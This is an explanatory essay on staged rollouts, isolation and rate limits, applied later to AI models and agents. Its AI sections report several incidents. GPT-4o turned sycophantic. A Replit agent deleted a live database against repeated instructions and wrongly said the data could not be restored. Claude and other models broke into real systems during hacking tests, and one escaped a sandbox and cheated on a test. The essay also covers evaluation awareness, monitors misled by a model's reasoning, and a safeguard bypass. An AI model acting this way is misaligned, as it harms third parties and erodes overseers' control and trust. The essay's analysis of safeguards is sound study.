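Suppose one change in 100 is faulty, a fault that reaches everyone costs $100,000, and faults take an hour to appear on average. For a routine change that costs $10 an hour to delay, the best wait before full release is 4.6 hours. For a security patch, the cost of delay includes the risk of a break-in. If each hour of delay carries a 1-in-200 chance of a break-in that would also cost $100,000, delay costs $500 an hour and the best wait falls to 42 minutes. At $1,000 an hour or more, the best wait is zero.

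### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Operators of many websites faced this choice at the same time in October 2026. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release. This staged rollout started with a large share of the machines instead of a small one, to protect as many sites as possible before attackers learned of the flaws.

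The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on October 20, two days before the planned release. The patches came out the next day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17 and says mass activity began shortly after the release.

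Some operators avoided both risks by shutting down. Security agencies in several countries advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider going offline (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems down until it could patch them safely, and some users temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. Britain ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Engineers can test a patch on an offline site without exposing anyone, but shutting down guarantees an outage to prevent a break-in that might never have happened.

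InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had installed. An up-to-date list of what each machine ran would have saved them more time than skipping a canary.

The first wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come. He credits the early distribution of the patches and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security field overreacted. The absence of that wave does not settle the question, because it is consistent both with the patches and shutdowns having worked and with the danger having been smaller than people feared.

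Caution had already caused a much longer delay. A PHP developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but each proposed fix risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash servers or forcing changes to many extensions. The security team feared choosing the wrong fix, and work stalled repeatedly over months. Nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw, so waiting seemed to carry almost no risk. In August 2026, researchers using AI tools showed that an attacker could use it to take over servers, which made waiting much more dangerous. Whittaker argues that AI is speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. If so, engineers should assume a higher c for any known flaw, even one that nobody has yet exploited.

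### Complexity and stale flags

A service with ten cells has ten databases to maintain and ten sets of alarms to watch. In their AWS slides, *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, Begg and Kang (2025) add the tools that create cells, move customers between them and combine their measurements, a management system they call "critical infrastructure, not an afterthought." This system has to keep the cells balanced as customers grow. If one cell comes to hold 40% of the customers, its failure affects 40% of them instead of the 10% it would affect under an even split. Begg and Kang advise testing customer moves continuously with dummy accounts.

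Feature flags accumulate in a similar way. Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, call a flag *stale* once its feature is permanently on or off for everyone and the flag no longer serves a purpose. Until someone deletes the flag and the unused code, developers have to work around that code and keep testing it, and an error in the flag system could switch it back on. Developers often leave stale flags in place because they have newer work, and sometimes because the flag's author has left the company.

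Uber built Piranha to delete the code left behind by obsolete feature flags. An engineer or a weekly job gives it the flag's name and the value to keep. Piranha replaces the flag with that value throughout the program, removes the branches that can no longer run and sends the result to the flag's author for approval. Between December 2017 and May 2019, it proposed deletions for 1,381 flags, 17% of Uber's total. More than 85% of the proposals compiled and passed their tests, and developers accepted 65% without changes.

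Piranha's fixed rules did not suit DoorDash, where a flag's name, the code that reads it and the code it controls are in separate files. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, count more than 56,000 flags at the company, 1,659 of them stale, with about 2,300 new ones each month. DoorDash estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours. If every new flag eventually has to be removed this way, the work would occupy 14 to 29 full-time engineers.

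DoorDash now uses AI agents to remove feature flags. One agent looks up the flag's current value in production, an engineer confirms it, and another agent edits the code and runs the tests. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 at the first attempt and 14 after revisions, and had to step in on the other five. On average, a removal took 14 minutes and cost $4.79, not counting the engineers' time for checking. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs caused by the 50 removals, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 6%. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes similar work at Google.

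Automatic flag removal can also delete a safeguard. DoorDash classifies a flag as stale after 90 days without a change, unless it is on a list of exceptions. A kill switch may go unchanged for years, so engineers have to remember to add each one to the list.

### Who goes first

Suppose a service has five faulty releases a year, and each spends 30 minutes on a canary group of 1% of users. If the same people are always in the group, they experience two and a half hours of faults a year and everyone else experiences none. Choosing a new group each time leaves the total harm unchanged but spreads it across all users, who can each expect about a minute and a half of faults a year.

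A canary machine that receives random requests automatically spreads the risk of a bad release across users. A rollout that follows a fixed order of regions, cells or customer plans exposes the same people first every time. Cells can therefore make exposure less equal unless engineers rotate the order in which they update them.

Employees who test a new version usually know they are testing it, as do the customers Microsoft invites into Azure's canary regions, but a visitor whose request happens to reach a canary machine almost certainly doesn't know. Cloudflare updates some customers on its free plan first, though it has at least published the order of its updates.

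A company can defend starting a rollout with free customers on the grounds that it has promised more to paying customers, whose fees support the free service. But what customers pay is a poor measure of how much an outage would harm them. A clinic or charity may use a free plan because it has little money, yet depend on its website as much as a large shop does. Free customers are also a poor canary group for features that only paying customers can use.

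Releasing a change to some users first is easiest to justify when the company tells them, lets them opt out and expects nothing worse than a short interruption. If a fault could destroy data or expose private records, a quick rollback would not undo the harm, so the company has a stronger duty to start with its own employees or with volunteers. Going first can also be an advantage. In the PHP emergency, the biggest hosts received protection early, while small operators had to wait for the public release.

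### Where a small service should stop

AWS advises customers to weigh spare capacity against the value of keeping their service running. The yearly benefit of any protective measure is

outage hours avoided × loss per hour − yearly cost

A measure is worth buying if it costs less per hour of downtime avoided than the service loses per hour of downtime. The table applies this test to a hypothetical small service that is down for ten hours a year and spends $20,000 a year on servers. Each row counts only the hours that the measures above it have not already prevented.

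| Measure | Yearly cost | Hours avoided | Cost per hour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts and retry limits | $500 | 2 | $250 |
| One canary machine and a tested rollback | $2,000 | 4 | $500 |
| 50% more servers, to survive the loss of a zone | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Ten cells and the tools to run them | $150,000 | 1.5 | $100,000 |

If an hour of downtime costs this service $1,000, no measure beyond the canary is worth its cost. Extra servers become worthwhile above $10,000 an hour, and cells only above $100,000. A larger company would pay more for each measure, but many of the tools cost about the same to build for 1,000 customers as for a million, so protection usually becomes better value as a service grows.

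Expected cost understates the risk to a company that a single failure could bankrupt. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the first might bankrupt a small firm. Such a firm should spend more than the expected cost would justify to prevent the few failures it could not survive, such as the loss of all its customers' data. A tested backup often prevents that loss for much less money than a set of cells.

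### Fewer parts before more walls

A company can also reduce failures by having fewer parts that can fail. Suppose a request needs 30 services, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently. All 30 work at the same time only 97% of the time, so requests fail for about 260 hours a year. If the company could merge them into three equally reliable services, requests would fail for about 26 hours a year, even without cells or circuit breakers.

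Uber's experience gives this view some support. The company runs about 6,000 services, and around half of the calls between them go from a more important service to a less important one. Before it could safely shut down the less important services, its tools found 4,155 cases in which the failure of one could spread to a service that had to keep running. Bansal and colleagues write that Uber would ideally have cleaned up these dependencies before introducing the new failover system, although the cleanup would take several years.

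Merging services into one program means that a memory leak in one function can crash everything, and that hundreds of teams sharing one release have to wait for one another. Engineers can get much of the benefit of merging by making dependencies optional, so that a shop, for example, can still show a product page without recommendations. If 27 of 30 services are optional, a request depends on only the other three. Uber, which has hundreds of teams, fixed many of its dependencies this way. A company with ten engineers has less reason to run 30 services, and it needs no timeouts, retry budgets or circuit breakers between parts it has merged into one program.

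## Staged rollouts applied to AI models

An AI language model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. A server program uses them to produce text. A company that hosts a model can release a new version in stages, as it would any other program. This limits harm if the harm appears soon, shows up in the company's measurements, can be seen in a small share of traffic, and stops once the company restores the old version. Harm from AI models often doesn't meet all of these conditions.

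### More traffic, or more kinds of user

"Staged release" has two meanings in AI. One is the staged rollout described so far, in which a new version receives a growing share of requests. The other is staged access, in which a developer opens a model to broader and broader groups of people because it fears some of them will misuse the model.

OpenAI popularized staged release with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published the weights of only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Each stage made a larger model available for anyone to download.

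In 2026, Anthropic staged access by type of user for Claude Mythos, a model highly skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, it gave a preview to about 150 organizations that were cyber defenders or providers of critical software, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, it released the next version under two names, with the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to the existing partners and released Fable 5 to everyone with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests on dangerous subjects and pass them to an older model. The classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The November versions keep the same division, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

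Releasing a model first to a random 1% of traffic would be a poor way to limit misuse. The exposure formula assumes that harm grows with the share of users who have the new version, but one attacker in that 1% could use the model to find a flaw in widely used software and attack everyone who runs that software. Developers would do better to start with people they have reason to trust.

The developer also needs a different check between stages, because a successful attack looks like any other successful request in the server's logs. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. By the rule of three, a team that finds nothing in 1,000 hours could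 still average one discovery every 330 hours, an amount of work that a few hundred attackers could do in an afternoon.

Staged access also depends on telling users apart. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Access resumed on July 1.

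### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, described what the company had known before the release.

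The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the *reward signals*, the scores that training teaches a model to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the favorable results, and it released the model based on the results.

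The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

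OpenAI did its closest monitoring after the update had reached everyone, but the A/B test had already served as a canary, and the model passed it. A slower rollout, with more time at 1%, would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something else.

An invented example shows how user approval can favor the worse model. In 98% of conversations, two models are equally good, and users approve of 60% of each model's answers. In the other 2%, the user proposes a harmful plan. The old model objects and gets 30% approval, while the new one agrees and gets 80%. Overall approval rises from 59.4% to 60.4%, entirely because the new model agrees with harmful plans. With about 38,000 ratings for each model, a canary analysis would probably find the improvement statistically significant, and collecting more ratings would only increase engineers' confidence in the worse model.

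Ratings are an especially weak check on a model trained to earn them, because any flaw in the ratings affects both the model and its test. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates first. Volunteers can describe problems that a thumbs-up button doesn't capture, but they may be less likely than other users to rely on the chatbot for personal advice, a use that was more common than OpenAI had expected.

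### Three faults inside an average

User approval misled OpenAI, but objective tests can also miss a fault. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how Anthropic served worse answers for weeks without changing its models' weights.

The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The routing was "sticky," so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests would probably go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

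The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A model writes by giving each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the TPU. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were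 on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users reported. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a task could still succeed after a bad token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tracked the faults down only after many users had complained.

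The routing fault was in effect a canary that nobody was watching. It stayed at 0.8% for 24 days, much longer than the 12 hours AWS waits after its first wave, and then spread to many more users. Suppose a healthy server answers 80% of test questions correctly and a wrongly configured one answers 70%. The formula for comparing error rates shows how many questions engineers would need:

| What engineers compare with a healthy service | Correct answers | Questions needed in each group |
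|---|---|---|
| The whole service, with 0.8% of requests misrouted | 79.92% | 3.9 million |
| The whole service, with 16% misrouted | 78.4% | 10,000 |
| Only the servers receiving misrouted requests | 70% | 290 |

Engineers therefore gain far more from testing each group of servers separately than from adding questions to a test of the whole service. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its production systems and has developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

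### Changes around the model

Claude Code drew another run of complaints in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software surrounding the model, whose weights were again not the cause.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | March 4 | April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
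| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns to an idle session | March 26 | April 10 | The model forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | Worse programming |

The first change worked as designed. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. A canary can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter wait. Anthropic told users they could turn the setting back up, but most left it alone.

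The second change contained a bug. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again at every turn. Reviewers, automated tests and employees who used the tool all missed this. An ordinary automated test wouldn't leave a session idle for an hour, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested builds meant for the public. A canary with real users would have included idle sessions, but its engineers would still have needed a way to measure how much the model was forgetting.

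Anthropic tested the third change, an instruction in the system prompt, for several weeks and found no decline. Later, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. In one of these tests, the instruction lowered scores by 3% on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish this from the usual variation in complaints. For any change that might make the model less capable, the company has promised gradual rollouts, broader tests and "soak periods," another name for bake time. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

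### Rare behavior and recognizable tests

OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose each has one conversation a week, and a new model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10 million. After full release, this would happen about 50 times a week. A canary release to 1% of users would cover 5 million conversations a week, so it would have to run for six weeks to have a 95% chance of including even one case.

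Someone would then have to recognize the dangerous advice, which is harder than noticing a crash because it can be as fluent as good advice and leaves no error message. Engineers could have another AI system read every conversation. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise 5,000 false alarms a week in the canary, or 10,000 for each real case.

Developers therefore write tests to provoke rare behavior instead of waiting for it. But a model may recognize such a test and behave better than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

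A canary is harder for a model to recognize as a test, because the requests come from real users and contain no sign that the model is being tested. Replaying copies of real requests has some of the same benefit. But a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, such as access to another company's systems, would probably pass the canary because no such opportunity came up. Testers can create the opportunity artificially, but that makes the test easier to recognize. Passing both kinds of test is more reassuring than passing either alone, though a model could still pass both and later cause harm.

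### When the traffic itself changes

Some companies release a new model because changing conditions have made the old one less accurate. A fraud detector, for example, gets worse as criminals change their methods, so its owner retrains it on recent data. A canary release limits the harm from a bad retrained model, but it also keeps the outdated model in use for longer.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured this tradeoff. Their controller retrains a model only when the data have changed, enough correct answers are available and the model has measurably worsened. It then puts each retrained model through a two-stage canary. They compared the controller with six other policies on 13 data streams, five of them partly artificial. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

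When the penalty for retraining was no higher than for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the old model kept making mistakes while the canary delayed its replacement. When the penalty was higher, the controller did better than retraining after every detected change, retraining on a schedule or never retraining, but only on four streams and within a limited range of penalties. The researchers had predicted that the controller would never do much worse than simpler policies, but they report that the results do not support this.

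Running both models at the same time, as in an ordinary controlled experiment, keeps the comparison fair on today's traffic but doesn't show which model will be better next month. Correct answers can also arrive late. If a bank takes three weeks to confirm that a payment was fraudulent, it can judge a new model in a canary only on payments at least three weeks old. These experiments used predictions that eventually turn out to be right or wrong, whereas many chatbot conversations have no single right answer.

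If a broken sensor makes the data look as though the world has changed, retraining teaches the model the fault, so rolling back is the right response in principle. But on the stream designed to test this case, the controller rolled back and still scored lower than policies that simply retrained.

### What a rollback can restore

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users when the export order took immediate effect, and OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. Google and Cloudflare can reverse a setting in minutes, but OpenAI was able to partly fix the problem sooner by changing the system prompt. Neither withdrawing a model nor changing its prompt can undo a decision someone made on its bad advice or a break-in it has already helped with.

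Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. They can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep running and sharing it. Each stage of the GPT-2 release was therefore irreversible. The months between stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of the smaller versions before it published a larger one. If it had found any, it could only have withheld the remaining versions.

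Downloading a model also removes the safeguards that make Anthropic's kind of staged access possible. The classifiers around Fable are separate programs on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes how flagged cybersecurity requests now usually go to one older model and flagged biology requests to another. Anthropic can adjust these rules whenever testers find a weakness. Someone with Fable's weights could run the model without the classifiers, which would in effect give them the unrestricted Mythos. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to do almost all the useful checking before release, although it can first host the model for a while and watch how people use it.

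### The same weights in every cell

Dividing a hosted model's servers into cells still helps against faults in the servers. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak on the company's own service, 0.18% at its peak on Amazon's cloud, and fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The other two faults did not affect either cloud. But the separation made diagnosis harder, because users of different systems reported different problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes outside engineers' comments on the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

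Cells do not isolate errors that come from the weights. Anthropic's Jason Clinton, quoted in Willison (2024), said that tens of thousands of identical servers each load the same unchanging file. If the model has learned something false, the error is present in every cell. In the beta-factor model, β is close to 1 for such errors. Updating one cell at a time helps only during a rollout, while some cells still have the old weights.

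Asking the same model several times removes only some mistakes. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a second attempt may avoid a mistake made in the first. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 30% of the time, independently at each attempt, the majority of three answers is wrong 21.6% of the time. But three attempts are no better than one if the model gets the same 30% of questions wrong every time.

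Using a different model as a check helps more, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Comparing their answers would then expose two thirds of the questions that both got wrong, but it exposes only 40% when the models agree 60% of the time.

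That figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would correct the first. When only one model is wrong, their answers differ, so the user can still see that there is a problem. But Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

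A second model costs money for every request it checks, and engineers have to test each prompt change on both models. A company could limit the expense by checking only answers that could do serious harm and sending any disagreements between the models to a person. It could also keep a second model ready in case it has to withdraw the first. Correlated errors matter less here, because the replacement only has to lack the fault that caused the withdrawal.

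## Isolation and rate limits applied to AI agents

An AI *agent* is a language model that acts through tools. Software gives the model a task and a list of actions, such as running a command, querying a database or opening a web page. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats, sometimes for hours. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do harm, such as deleting data, without anyone following its advice, so engineers have to limit what each agent can reach and how fast it can act.

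### Familiar limits, applied to an agent

| Mechanism | Counterpart for an agent | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bulkhead | A *sandbox* (a closed-off computer or network) and a login that opens only what the task needs | What the agent can reach |
| Rate limit | Caps on actions per hour and spending per day | How much it can do before anyone notices |
| Staged rollout | Work on a copy first, reversible steps, and human approval for the rest | How far a mistake travels between checks |
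| Kill switch | Withdrawal of the agent's login | How long a fault lasts |

These limits hold only if something outside the agent enforces them. A rule in the agent's instructions may change what the model tries to do, but a database will still carry out a forbidden command if the agent's login permits it.

Agents need a spending cap because they can work around the clock and each step costs money. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set no such cap. Its spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company wanted heavy use, but an agent stuck in a loop could run up a similar bill without producing anything useful.

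### An agent that maintains a database

Suppose a company uses an agent to correct addresses and remove duplicates in its 10,000 customer records. On a normal day the agent changes 200 records, including 20 that it deletes. Its login lets it edit addresses and mark records as deleted, but not erase them, read payment details or access the backups. Records marked as deleted can be recovered for 30 days.

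If a database of 10,000 records lets an AI agent change at most 50 records an hour, an agent that goes wrong for four hours before anyone notices can damage at most 200 records, or 2% of the total. The cap has to count records rather than commands, because a single command can change all 10,000. Ten agents with the same cap could still damage 2,000 records in those four hours, so the database also needs a limit on all agents combined.

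The agent tries each batch on a copy first, and a simple program checks the result for missing addresses or an unusual number of deletions. Approving every change, at a minute each, would take a person more than three hours a day, and they would probably soon stop reading the changes. Approving only the permanent deletions takes 20 minutes a day.

To stop the agent, engineers withdraw its login and close its open connections. They also group related changes into *transactions*, which the database applies completely or not at all, so that a sudden stop doesn't leave two customer records half merged.

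Isolation and rate limits don't catch an agent that slowly enters plausible but wrong addresses, because it never exceeds the limit. Someone has to compare a random sample of its changes with another source. If a fifth of the changes are wrong, checking ten a day will reveal at least one mistake on about 89% of days.

### Replit: eleven warnings and one database

SaaStr, a community for software businesses, lost a live database in July 2025 because its agent had none of these boundaries. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. On the ninth day, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. He had not realized that Replit's apps at the time used one database for both testing and live data.

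The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made this up or not known the recovery options. The second explanation is plausible because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. In either case, an operator should not have to rely on the component that failed to learn how to recover.

Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for testing and live use and restricting the agent to the test database by default. This restriction would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent followed its instructions. The company also added one-click recovery and a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubts that this mode can enforce a true freeze on changes.

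### Amazon: a tool with an engineer's permissions

In February 2026, the Financial Times linked a 13-hour AWS interruption in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment," according to Reuters' summary of the article.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said any tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default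 asks for authorization before it acts. Gizmodo replied that an agent made this error, even though a person could have made it too.

These explanations are compatible, since excess permissions made the deletion possible and an agent could then use them. Neither shows whether agents cause damage with excess permissions more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. But even at the same error rate per action, an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person will make ten times as many mistakes. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which adds an approval step that does not depend on how one engineer configures a tool.

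### One test environment, four AI companies

AI companies test how well their models can hack by asking them to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, mistakenly left some of its environments connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organizations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributes all four companies' disclosures to the same issue. Google was the last to confirm its case, in September. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information.

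One supplier's mistake removed the isolation around four competitors' models, which made this a common-cause failure. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause does not make the cases a single incident. Each was a separate break-in for the organizations that the models entered.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents involving different Claude models. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized that the systems were real, but in most reruns from the same point it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software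 library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its environment a simulation. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them partly to the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and took harmful actions to complete their tasks. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

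### Faults that look for a way through

An AI agent pursuing a task may try other routes when it meets a limit, which most software faults don't do. A memory leak, for example, fills whatever memory it can reach but doesn't try to get around a limit.

Suppose a boundary has 1,000 routes through it, and engineers have left one open by mistake. A fault that takes a route at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An agent that tries a different route every minute will find the opening in less than 17 hours, and Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Years without a leak from ordinary faults are therefore weak evidence that a boundary will contain an agent. Engineers have to look for gaps as persistently as the agent might, and remove connections the task does not need.

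Irregular's environments provide little evidence about this kind of search because the connection was already open. The company stressed that its case was not a "sandbox escape," according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In a separate, more relevant case, an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the models involved were trying to cheat on the test.

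Anthropic later built simulated tasks that recreate parts of these incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one of them, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in such ways about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. In the Replit and Amazon cases, the agents' permissions already allowed the damage, so they did not need to find a gap.

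Unlike a memory leak, an agent can also respond to being told where the boundary is. None of the four sets of instructions said which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Clear limits and a working way to give up therefore make an agent less likely to test a boundary, though they cannot replace the boundary.

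Monitoring must be as independent as other health checks. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. Another set of monitors, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as not real.

### GitHub: agents as load

Even agents that behave well can overload the services they use. In October 2025, GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because of agents. One *pull request*, a proposed code change, can involve a dozen systems, including storage, search and permissions.

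According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, monthly commits (saved sets of changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. On August 17, traffic reached a new peak and one component failed to scale with it. The failure spread to other services, and the outage lasted almost eight hours. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI service, also set off a retry loop that engineers had to stop before they could safely restore traffic. GitHub is now applying retry budgets throughout its services and removing shared dependencies.

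A canary release would not have prevented this outage, because no code or configuration change caused it. Token buckets can limit one runaway agent, but they don't help much when millions of customers each send somewhat more traffic.

Growth also uses up spare capacity while a staged rollout is paused, though pausing is usually the safe choice. GitHub was moving its traffic to Azure in steps and stopped for about a month after an incident on May 21 (GitHub, 2026). Commits were growing by about 20% a month, so if traffic grew at the same rate, the system had to carry about a fifth more by the end of the pause.

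### Three times as many changes

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that wanted its engineers to double their pull requests with AI. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 changes before, there are now 310, so the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that people review also rose, from 89 to about 211, but more of those reviews are approvals without a comment.

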